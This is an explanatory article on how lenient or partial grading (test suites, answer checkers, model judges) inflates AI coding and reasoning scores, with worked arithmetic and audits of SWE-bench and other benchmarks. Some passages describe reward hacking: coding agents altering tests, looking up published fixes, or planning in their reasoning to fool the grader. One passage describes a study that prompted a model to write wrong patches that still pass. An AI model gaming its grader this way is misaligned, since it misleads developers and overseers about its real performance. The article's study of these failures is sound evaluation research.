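# How lenient or partial grading lets machine learning systems score higher than they perform

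## Graders, scores and what counts as gaming

Developers train and judge machine learning systems by scores. A grader is whatever turns an output into a score. It can be a suite of software tests, a program that compares an answer with an answer key, a rubric, a second model acting as judge, or a person. Researchers call a grader a verifier when it is automatic, a reward model when it is itself a trained model, and a proxy when they want to stress that its score only stands in for the real goal. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the examples of passing tests as a proxy for working code and user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation. A score can therefore rise while the ability it is meant to measure stays the same or declines. This happens most easily when the grader accepts wrong work or leaves most of the work unchecked.

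### A coding model and its tests

For example, a coding model may have to fix a bug in SymPy, an open-source Python library for symbolic mathematics. One SymPy function finds the nth roots of a number modulo p, and a user reported that it did not return the root zero when p divides the number. The model receives this report and the unrepaired code, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. A test suite then runs the patched program and returns a pass or a fail.

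The SymPy bug is one of 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each problem comes with two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and passes once the bug is fixed. The other passes both before and after the fix, to catch patches that break something else. The model doesn't see the tests, and its patch succeeds only if it passes all of them.

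A suite like this can be used to evaluate a model, with the share of problems passed as a score that a company can publish and others can compare, or to train one, with each pass or fail as a reward that updates the model. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a pipeline that builds training tasks in bulk from changes that developers have already merged into their projects. The pipeline separates each repair from the tests that came with it, restores the project to its broken state, and accepts a grading script only if the script fails on the broken code and passes on the repaired code. This check shows that the script can tell one wrong program from one right one, but not how many other wrong programs it would accept.

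The usual training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of it. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it assigns probabilities to possible outputs. The policy writes a group of answers to the same problem, and the grader gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward, usually divides by the group's standard deviation, and then adjusts the policy to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

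Suppose the model writes eight patches for the SymPy bug and two of them pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing patch gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failing patch about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. If one of the two passing patches is wrong in a way the tests miss, it gets the same +1.7 as the right one, because the weight depends only on the test results. Gupta and Joshi point out that the method amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including mistakes.

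### Wrong grades

A false pass is a wrong output that the grader accepts, and a false fail is a right output that it rejects. Statisticians call them false positives and false negatives. On the SymPy bug, a fix that returns the zero root for the numbers in the tests but misses it for others would be a false pass. False fails have actually occurred on this bug, because the developers' original change repaired three faults in the function and the tests cover all three, but the problem statement describes only one. OpenAI found that models often repaired the described fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

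False passes and false fails have separate rates, each with its own denominator. Suppose a model writes 100 patches, 50 of them right, and the test suite accepts 45 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. The false-pass rate is 15 out of 50 wrong patches, or 30%, and the false-fail rate is 5 out of 50 right patches, or 10%. The measured score is 60%, while the true success rate, meaning the share of outputs that do what the task's author meant to require, is 50%. This suite is a lenient grader because, on balance, it scores outputs above their true quality. Leniency is a net figure, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A suite with five false passes and five false fails would give the correct score of 50%. That might be accurate enough for a leaderboard, but in training the suite would still reward five wrong patches and penalise five right ones.

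Measuring how lenient a grader is requires a strict grader, which is more accurate but costs more. The score gap is the measured score minus the strict grader's score for the same outputs. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified problems. The models scored about 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than on the tests. METR had adjusted this figure for the maintainers' own inconsistency, because they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written patches that the projects had merged.

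So a strict grader makes false fails too. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found the same problem with a stricter test suite, which used about a hundred tests per task instead of about three. An audit could confirm that the code was wrong in just under half of the rewarded programs that passed the original suite but failed the stricter one. What counts as wrong also depends on the task. In METR's study, maintainers rejected some patches for bugs and others for code quality, which tests of this kind don't measure. A clumsy patch that works is a false pass if the task was to write something the project would merge, but not if it was only to fix the bug.

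### Partial grading

A score can mislead even when every grade is right, because the grader may have checked only part of the work, such as some of the outputs. METR's maintainers mostly reviewed patches that had passed the tests, and METR counted the rest as failures. To test that assumption, METR also gave them 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and they found one problem on which the tests had rejected valid work. An audit applies a strict grader to a chosen or random subset of outputs, as METR did here.

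In other cases the grader covers every output but checks only part of each. All test suites work this way, since they run a program on only a few of its many possible inputs. So does a fact-checker who verifies a fixed number of claims however long the answer is. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) calculates how many claims a checker must verify when an answer is equally likely to contain no false claims or two. To be at least 80% sure that an answer that passes has no false claims, the checker must verify 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80.

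The remaining form of partial grading is to grade only some of a model's attempts. A developer might run the model eight times on the SymPy bug and submit only the most promising patch. The grade for that patch may be correct, but it reflects eight tries and the developer's choice among them. A reader who takes it for the result of a single try will expect too much of the model.

### Goodhart's law

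If the outputs stayed the same, a grader's errors would be fixed, and one careful audit could measure them. Using the score to choose between outputs or to train on them makes the errors harder to handle, because it changes which outputs the grader receives. Goodhart's law describes the general problem. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The law is more often quoted as saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argue that this saying covers at least four different mechanisms.

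*Regressional* Goodhart requires only noise in the score. If a score equals true quality plus random error, selecting the highest score also selects for favourable error. Suppose forty versions of a coding model take a short benchmark and luck accounts for half the variance in their scores. On a simple model with normal distributions, if the top version scores ten points above average, it is only about five points better than average, though still the best choice available. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

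*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation produces outputs unlike those on which the grader was shown to work. A test suite may separate good patches from bad ones very well as long as the bad ones contain the mistakes human programmers make, because its writers had those mistakes in mind. Long training can lead a model to produce patches with quite different mistakes, and passing the tests may then be much weaker evidence that a patch is good. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that with learned graders, high scores usually go with real quality early in training, but the link breaks once the policy reaches kinds of output that were rare in the grader's training data.

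In the *causal* variant, score and quality are correlated, but raising the score does not raise the quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a learned grader may treat length as a sign of quality. Optimising against that grader then yields longer answers that are no better.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent with its own goals manipulates the measure. The usual example, which may be a legend, is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. In grading, the equivalent is a coding agent that alters the tests instead of fixing the program. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this variant aside in 2022 because its models were too weak for such strategies. By 2026, the Qwen Team was cataloguing them in the records of its own coding agent.

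### When a proxy is hackable

Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and it gives no test for whether a particular grader is open to it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supplied one. Write J₁(π) for the proxy return of a policy π, meaning the total reward it can expect from the grader, and J₂(π) for its true return. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

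J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner when clean. If the robot earns points for only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is incomplete but unhackable, because no change in which rooms it cleans can raise its reward and leave the owner worse off. If it earns a point for only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer. Omissions from a grader can therefore be harmless, depending on how much the omitted things are worth together.

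The definition is demanding because one bad pair of policies is enough to rule out a proxy, whether or not training would ever move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system may adopt any policy, including randomised ones, a proxy is safe in this sense only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that this is too restrictive to be useful. It also notes that optimising the exact opposite of the true reward would lower the true reward, yet hardly anyone would call that reward hacking, because the opposite was never a reasonable proxy. It starts instead from proxies that correlate with the true reward, and looks for a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred. That seems closer to what people worry about in practice, though the older definition is simpler to apply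 to a test suite.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) applies the strict definition of hacking by sorting a model's outputs into correct outputs, false passes and rejected outputs. For simplicity, it assumes that the grader never rejects a correct output. The training reward is then the share of correct outputs plus the share of false passes, whatever the split between them. Suppose training raises a coding model's pass rate from 60% to 70%, while false passes grow from 10% of accepted patches to 30%. Correct patches then fall from 54% of all patches to 49%. This is hacking under the strict definition, because the score rose while the model got worse. If false passes had grown to only 20% of accepted patches, correct patches would have risen to 56% of the total. That would not count as hacking, even though the gap between the pass rate and the share of correct patches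 would have more than doubled, from 6 points to 14.

### Gaming and its neighbours

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A pass rate can rise because models have become better at fixing bugs, in which case their scores under a strict grader rise too. It can also rise for reasons that have little to do with ability, only some of which are gaming. A system games its grader when optimisation has moved it towards behaviour that scores well but isn't what the grader was meant to reward. This is usually called reward hacking, and specification gaming and reward gaming mean much the same. Reward tampering is the special case in which a system corrupts the process that produces the reward.

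A grader can also pass wrong answers without being gamed. The Qwen Team distinguish passive false passes, which result from thin or badly aimed tests, from active ones, which an agent gets by exploiting a leak. The wrong programs rewarded in Zhang's experiment were passive false passes. They looked like sincere attempts, the models had made the same mistakes before any training, and the rate of rewarded false passes did not grow during training. The reward was too high throughout, but the models had not learned to seek out the errors. With more training or greater ability they might have, because the test suite accepted the same wrong program every time. Such an error is exploitable if the policy can learn to trigger it, which is impossible when errors occur at random.

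Leaked test answers are a separate problem because they can inflate a score even under strict grading. OpenAI compares them to exam questions that students have seen in advance. In one SWE-bench Verified problem, the tests require a parameter that the task description does not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from its knowledge of the project's later releases. A patch written from memory may work, in which case a strict grader would pass it too. The score gap would then be zero, but the score would still overstate how well the model handles bugs it has never seen. The Qwen Team does count it as gaming when an agent searches for the published fix during the task.

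Gaming does not require any intention to deceive. Skalse and colleagues mention an evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers when it was supposed to generate its own, although the process that produced it had no intentions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) argues that it is enough for something to keep the high-scoring outputs and drop the rest. Training does this by changing a model's parameters, but picking the best of several outputs or revising the prompt has a similar effect. In one case Wahi reports, an automatic prompt revision raised the pass rate for a system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new prompt used vocabulary that the judging model favoured. The system's precision at finding defects, its actual job, did not change. However, Rogero documents some recent agents whose reasoning includes plans to fool the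 grader, which may make gaming easier to spot.

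## How false passes inflate a score

### The score identity

The passes that a grader reports include right outputs and wrong ones. Write p for the true success rate, f for the false-pass rate and n for the false-fail rate. A share p of the outputs is right, and the grader accepts all of these except the fraction n. The other outputs, a share of 1 − p, are wrong, and the grader accepts the fraction f of them. Adding the two gives

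measured score = (1 − n)p + f(1 − p),

which rearranges to

measured score = f + (1 − f − n)p.

In the earlier example, the test suite had a 30% false-pass rate and a 10% false-fail rate, and the model was right half the time. The identity gives a score of 30% + 0.6 × 50% = 60%, which matches the count.

The first term, f, is what a model would score if all its answers were wrong. Statisticians call the bracket Youden's index, after W. J. Youden, who proposed it in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also credits C. S. Peirce, who wrote in 1884 about measuring the success of predictions. The index is 1 for a perfect grader. It is 0 for a grader that accepts wrong answers as often as right ones, and scores from such a grader carry no information about the model. An index between 0 and 1 shrinks differences, so with an index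 of 0.8, a real improvement of ten points raises the score by only eight. An evaluator who knows both error rates can estimate the true success rate by solving the identity for it.

### Why hard tasks suffer most

Suppose a grader has a false-pass rate of 15% and a false-fail rate of 5%, which makes Youden's index 0.8.

| True success rate | Measured score | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|
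| 10% | 23% | 59% |
| 40% | 47% | 19% |
| 75% | 75% | 5% |
| 90% | 87% | 2% |

The grader has the same error rates in every row. When the model is right 40% of the time, the grader adds seven points to the score, and about four in five passes are genuine. When the model is right 10% of the time, the score more than doubles, and most of the passes are false. Inflation is greater on hard tasks because they produce more wrong answers, and only wrong answers can be falsely passed. When the model is right 75% of the time, false passes and false fails cancel out, and above that the score is slightly too low.

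Fiedler's data show the same effect in a real grader. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. A second model, Mistral Large, read Gemma's reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the right choice. Gemma answered 73.8% of the mathematics questions correctly, and the judge scored it at 77.6%. In law, Gemma answered 33.4% correctly, and the judge scored it at 72.3%. The judge was more lenient in law, accepting about 72% of wrong answers compared with 49% in mathematics. But the identity implies that even with its mathematics error rates, the judge would have scored Gemma at about 62% in law, which is 29 points too high.

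Error rates vary with difficulty, but not always in the same direction. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that rejected 49% of right answers on the hardest quarter of its problems and 0.6% on the easiest. If the false-fail rate in the 10% case rose to 49%, the measured score would fall from 23% to about 19%. The score would be closer to the true 10%, but a larger share of the passes, 73%, would be false. Some graders are more lenient on easy tasks, which weakens the effect shown in the table.

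### When the weaker model wins

If a grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones (Youden's index above zero) and has the same error rates for every model, it can put two models in the wrong order only by chance. It shifts their scores and narrows the gap between them, but a systematic reversal requires error rates that differ between models. Suppose model A is right 50% of the time and the grader accepts 5% of its wrong answers, while model B is right 45% of the time and the grader accepts 20% of its wrong answers. If the grader accepts every correct answer, A scores 50% + 2.5% = 52.5% and B scores 45% + 11% = 56%. B leads by 3.5 points although its true accuracy is five points lower.

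In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found such a reversal at the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. They had language models write tests for code that the original tests missed, then write plausible but wrong patches and further tests to reject them. The top 30 agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and 2,184 of these (about 20%) failed the new ones. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. The runner-up's score fell less, from 77.4% to 65.4%, which put it in first. If the new tests are right and the old ones rejected no good patches, the old tests had accepted about 44% of the leader's wrong patches and 35% of the runner-up's.

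How much a ranking changes depends on the strict grader. *SWE-ABS* also rescored the agents with tests from the earlier *UTBoost* (2025), which had strengthened the tests for only 10 of the 500 problems. Under those tests, the leader lost one point and stayed first. But on the earlier leaderboard that *UTBoost* itself examined, it found enough wrong patches to change 11 of 45 places. Seven of the leader's passes were wrong, compared with three of the runner-up's, which erased the leader's four-problem lead.

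False fails can also reverse a ranking. In biology, Fiedler found that Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and a rival, Qwen 2.5 7B, 71.8%, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored them at 69.9% and 82.6%. It was lenient towards both models' wrong answers. The main difference was that it rejected about 25% of Gemma's right answers and only 1% of Qwen's.

A grader's error rates can vary with the ability of the model being graded. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, using the original tests as the grader and a much larger suite as the truth. The false-pass rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. A plausible reason is that stronger models make subtler mistakes. This pattern favours stronger models, so it is more likely to inflate the top model's score than to reverse a ranking.

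### Trying until something passes

Developers often let a model retry a task until the grader accepts an answer, a method known as resampling or rejection sampling. In the 10% case above, each try has a 9.5% chance of giving a right answer that passes and a 13.5% chance of giving a wrong one that passes. The chance of at least one pass in ten tries is 1 − 0.77¹⁰, or 93%. But only 41% of passing answers (9.5 out of every 23) are right, and more tries don't change that share.

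Iyengar gives the general formula. If a try passes with probability s, and is both right and passing with probability a, then the chance of ending with a right answer after N tries is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The chance of ending with a right answer is the chance that at least one answer passes, multiplied by the grader's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are right. Allowing ten tries instead of one raises the chance of ending with a right answer from 9.5% to 38%, but it also raises the pass rate from 23% to 93%, so the gap between the two grows from about 14 points to 54.

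This calculation assumes that every task has the same 10% chance of success on every try and that the tries are independent. It also assumes that the grader errs independently on each answer, with a probability that depends only on whether the answer is right. In practice, all these assumptions fail to some degree. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, it would find at least one right answer in ten tries on 96% of them. Iyengar calculates 61% from the measured solve rates, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

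Graders' mistakes are also correlated. In another mathematics set, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight judging models, so a second model often repeats the first one's mistake. Taking the majority of nine judgements on that set raised the false-pass rate slightly, from 50.7% to 53.4%, though on a set of hard science questions it cut false passes by a quarter. Test suites repeat their mistakes exactly. In one problem that Yu and colleagues describe, the original tests tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches passed even though they lacked the step that converts other passwords to text.

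When tasks differ in difficulty, extra tries lower the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of solving each task in one half of the set and no chance on the rest, so its average is still 10%. After one try, 41% of passes are right, as before. After ten tries, the share is 34%, because the model has already passed nearly all the solvable tasks and the later passes come mostly from tasks it can't solve.

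Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) that resampling can't lower the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, so a weak model has a ceiling however much computing power it uses. If a strong model's first answer is right more often than the weak model's accepted answers are, the weak model can never catch up. Many researchers at the time hoped that enough tries would let weak models match strong ones. The three tested their argument on HumanEval and a similar set of exercises, using the original tests as the grader and larger suites to determine which answers were correct. In many cases, even unlimited tries would not have brought a weaker model up to GPT-4o's accuracy on a single try.

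They also calculated the best number of tries when the penalty for a false pass was four times the value of a right answer. It was five or fewer for all four models they analysed this way, even with no penalty for the tries themselves. The harm a bug does varies so much between uses that this number is only an illustration. More generally, false passes made up a growing share of outcomes as tries increased, sharply for some models and slowly for others.

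Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce more false positives, which seems to contradict Iyengar because the two measure different rates. Iyengar measures the share of wrong answers that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues mainly measure the share of passes that are wrong. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong answers pass, while a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong answers pass. About 3% of the strong model's passes are false, against 12% of the weak model's, because the strong model gives far fewer wrong answers.

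### What sets the ceiling

A pass-or-fail test suite has a single false-pass rate, but many graders give a score, and the developer chooses the pass mark. Raising the mark lowers the false-pass rate but usually rejects more right answers. The grader's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted at every possible mark. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that, for a given question, this curve and the model's accuracy determine how well resampling works.

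If a model is right with probability p, and the grader accepts a share T of right answers and F of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

Tp / (Tp + F(1 − p)).

For a given success rate, the share of accepted answers that are right depends on the ratio of T to F. In the running example the ratio is 95 to 15, or about 6.3, which gives the 41% found above. For 90% of accepted answers to be right when the model succeeds 10% of the time, the grader would have to accept right answers at 81 times the rate it accepts wrong ones. When the model succeeds 40% of the time, a ratio of 13.5 is enough.

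With unlimited tries, a developer can set a very high pass mark and keep generating answers until one passes. If some right answers score higher than every wrong one, accuracy can reach 100%. Otherwise, the maximum accuracy depends on the grader's ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers that pass against the share of wrong answers that pass. The limit is set by the curve's slope at the strictest pass marks, where the false-pass rate approaches zero. The same limit applies if the developer generates a large batch and keeps the highest-scoring answer. A grader's average error rate can therefore be a poor guide to accuracy under heavy resampling, because the limit depends on the few wrong answers that the grader scores highest.

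A small trial provides little evidence about that part of the curve. In one of Dorner and colleagues' experiments on a school mathematics question, different graders gave almost identical results when choosing among up to three answers, then diverged as the number grew. The researchers prove that, without further knowledge of the curve, results from a few tries are compatible with eventual accuracy near zero or near perfect. The theorem applies to individual questions, but they saw a similar divergence between two graders across a whole benchmark.

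In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested the simpler case of a fixed verdict. They used 12 models as both solvers and graders, in 144 pairings, and allowed up to ten tries per problem. They predicted the gain from resampling by subtracting the solver's accuracy from the grader's precision. In the running example, that would be 41% − 10%, or 31 points. The prediction was closer to the actual gains at ten tries than at three, as expected, because the formula gives the limit that the gain approaches as tries increase. In their wider comparison of models, the predicted gains were smallest when a model graded its own answers.

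### Low pass marks and partial credit

Lowering the pass mark makes a grader more lenient, but that can be the right choice when the system gets few tries. Iyengar studied a coding agent and a model that estimated the chance that each of the agent's patches was correct. With one try per problem, accepting only patches rated at least 50% likely to be correct reduced the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the grader rejected good patches and there were no others to replace them. The best policy was no filter for one try, a low pass mark for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

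A fixed pass mark can also be more lenient towards one model than another. At the same pass mark, 16 of 19 learned graders accepted a larger share of wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from the 8-billion-parameter version. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set a separate pass mark for each model so that 90% of its right answers passed.

A low pass mark on a rubric can greatly inflate a score. Suppose a task has ten requirements and an agent meets each one 90% of the time, independently. It meets all ten only 35% of the time, but if the pass mark is seven out of ten, it passes 99% of the time. If the task needs all ten, almost two thirds of those passes are false.

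Partial credit raises a score even when no failed attempt is marked as a pass. The identity still applies if f stands for the average credit that failed attempts receive and n for the average credit that successful ones lose. An agent that fully completes 10% of its tasks and earns half marks on the rest has an average score of 55%, which is a fair measure of its progress but greatly overstates how often it succeeds. *ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through a computer's command line, reports both the share of tasks on which every required check passes and a weighted average of the checks. The average is useful because it distinguishes attempts that nearly succeeded from those that broke down early.

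*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) warns that partial credit can also hide one fatal violation among many satisfied items. One remedy is to give no credit when a critical item fails. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on PowerPoint tasks, rejected such a rule in favor of a softer one because the strict rule often gave nothing to attempts that had made real progress. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, gives zero when a mandatory requirement fails but otherwise allows partial credit. On its longer tasks, Claude Opus had the highest rate of full passes under both judging models. It also had the highest average reward under one judge but trailed Gemini by 0.005 under the other, although none of these differences was statistically conclusive.

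## Where graders are lenient, and by how much

Programs that compare an answer with a key accept almost no wrong answers, while some models acting as judges accept a third or more of them. Several kinds of grader err mainly by rejecting correct work. Published figures are hard to compare because researchers measure different things. Some report how often a model's ordinary mistakes pass. Others report the share of tasks for which a determined search finds at least one wrong output that passes, or the score an agent can reach without attempting the tasks. A test suite that catches nearly every ordinary mistake may still pass a wrong output found by such a search.

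### Test suites

A test suite tries only some of a program's possible inputs, so incorrect programs can pass, especially when there are few tests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold. The added tests lowered models' pass rates by as much as 19% to 29%, depending on how many tries the models had.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model (Claude Sonnet 4) to write incorrect patches that would still pass the tests for 49 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If the first round failed, the model saw the failure logs and tried again, for up to three rounds. It succeeded on 14 tasks (28.5%), nine of them in the first round. With one attempt per task, the same method succeeded on 4 of 16 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of coding tasks used for training.

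The 28.5% is the share of tasks on which at least one wrong patch passed, so it is not a false-pass rate. Rajan treats it as a minimum because a better attacker might succeed on more tasks. But the 14 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, and with a sample of 49, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 42%. The main evidence that the patches were wrong is that Rajan asked the attacker to write wrong ones.

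Rajan then compared the pass rates of 134 public submissions to the benchmark on the 14 weak tasks and on the other 35. The average was 25.6 percentage points higher on the weak tasks. Among tasks that developers had rated as equally difficult, it was 14.1 points higher, and 123 of the 134 submissions scored higher on the weak ones. Rajan concludes that leading models do produce more wrong patches that pass when the tests are weak.

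Easier tasks could produce the same result. Controlling for difficulty removed 45% of the difference, and the control is crude because the ratings only sort tasks into a few broad bands by how long a developer would need. Weak tests also pass more correct patches. If the tests on the other 35 tasks require details that the problem description leaves out, they reject correct patches and lower the scores there.

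The large number of submissions adds less support than it seems to, because they all attempted the same 49 tasks. If a few of the 14 happen to be easy, nearly every model will do better on that group. For a model that passes 60% of tasks, the difference between its pass rates on 14 tasks and on 35 has a standard error of about 15 points. Adding more models can't average out the luck of which tasks fell into which group. Rajan's 95% interval, 11.8 to 16.5 points, is calculated as if each submission were separate evidence, so it is probably much too narrow.

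Inspecting the patches that passed would be the direct test, but Rajan does not report doing this. Wrong patches do pass in real submissions, since stronger tests by Yu and colleagues rejected about 20% of passing patches across the benchmark. If stricter tests rejected a much larger share on the 14 weak tasks than on the other 35, false passes would explain part of the 14 points. Even then, the wrong patches could be honest mistakes rather than exploitation.

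OpenAI audited the same benchmark in February 2026 and found mainly the opposite fault, tests that can reject working patches. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests accepted only a particular implementation. One suite imports a new function by a name that isn't in the problem description, so a working patch that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description did not include, as with the SymPy bug.

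These are false fails. The audit sampled problems that a model often fails, so it could find tests that are too strict but would miss most tests that are too lenient, because problems with lenient tests look solved. The 59.4% covers only the audited problems. If the other 362 problems in the benchmark were sound, about 16% of the whole benchmark would be faulty. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the audit as having found tests that wrong solutions could pass, which reverses the audit's main finding.

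OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, partly because of these faults and partly because every leading model it tested had been trained on some of the problems or fixes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. A review by AI agents and a researcher found that tests that check too little were the main fault in 4.1% of tasks, while engineers put the figure at 9.4%. Both figures are far below Rajan's 28.5%, but the reviewers named only the main fault in tasks that a filter had already flagged, whereas Rajan's attacker tried to break every task it was given.

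### Passing tests and earning a merge

A project's maintainers judge a patch on more than whether it passes the tests. In METR's study, maintainers from three projects reviewed patches for 95 problems without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. After adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR estimates that they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

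The 24-point gap between the tests and the maintainers overstates how often the tests pass patches that don't work, because maintainers rejected some patches only for poor code quality. The reasons for rejection changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which its passing patches failed to fix the problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality.

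The gap was about the same when METR also counted every patch that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, so objections to minor flaws do not seem to explain it. METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had one attempt each, while a human contributor would normally revise a patch after the first review. The result can't be compared directly with an earlier METR comparison, which used METR's own reviewers, one model and 18 tasks with much larger changes, averaging over 500 lines against about 17 here.

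*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built around the maintainers' standard. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and lesser matters of quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. One task was to add a function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of each long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, so a test of the output alone would pass the patch. It still failed a blocker, because a later change to the new function would split the warnings in two.

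Lu and colleagues report a false-pass rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, but elsewhere they describe the same 81% as a reduction in misclassifications, which would include false fails. The figure comes from the benchmark's maker, and the tasks are private. Epoch AI marks the next version "Not enough info" on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page.

In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standard for merging and made the tasks larger, with reference solutions that touch 67% more files. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%. Other models lost more, and SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, moving from third place to last among the six models compared. These drops don't measure how lenient the older version was, because harder tasks lower scores even if the grading stays the same.

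### Answer checkers

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a key. It may reject a right answer written in a form its rules don't cover, such as 0.5 for 1/2. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of right answers on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and accepted no wrong ones. On general science questions, where answers vary more in form, such checkers recognised only 35% to 58% of right answers. In another study they cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

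How lenient a grader is depends heavily on its settings. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key. The step that extracts the answer can alone change a model's score on MATH by up to ten points. Two laboratories could therefore report quite different scores for the same outputs without either making an obvious mistake.

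Some false passes occur because the answer key is wrong or the checker's tolerance is too loose. One configuration accepted answers that were off by one when the numbers were large. A checker that compares only the final answer with the key will also accept a right answer reached by bad reasoning, which is a false pass if the task was to produce a valid argument.

### Model judges

The main reason to use a model judge is that it can recognise a right answer in an unexpected form. On MATH-500, though, the judge in the same study rejected 16.2% of right answers, more than the rule-based checker did, and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Fiedler's judge accepted even more wrong answers, 49% in mathematics and 72% in law. Gupta and Joshi also cite a learned mathematics grader that erred the other way, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of right ones.

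Narrowing what a model judge has to decide makes grading much more accurate. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents that operate a simulated phone, compared two graders on 450 hand-labelled runs. The first, a model judge alone, agreed with the labels on 72% of runs. It recognised 83% of the successful runs, but only 53% of the runs it passed were successful. These figures imply that about 31% of the runs were successful and that the judge also passed about a third of the failed ones, so it would have reported a score of about 48%. The second grader compares every action that changes something on the phone with an annotated solution. It requires exact matches for items such as identifiers and uses a model only to judge flexible text. It recognised 95% of the successful runs, and 99% of the runs it passed were successful.

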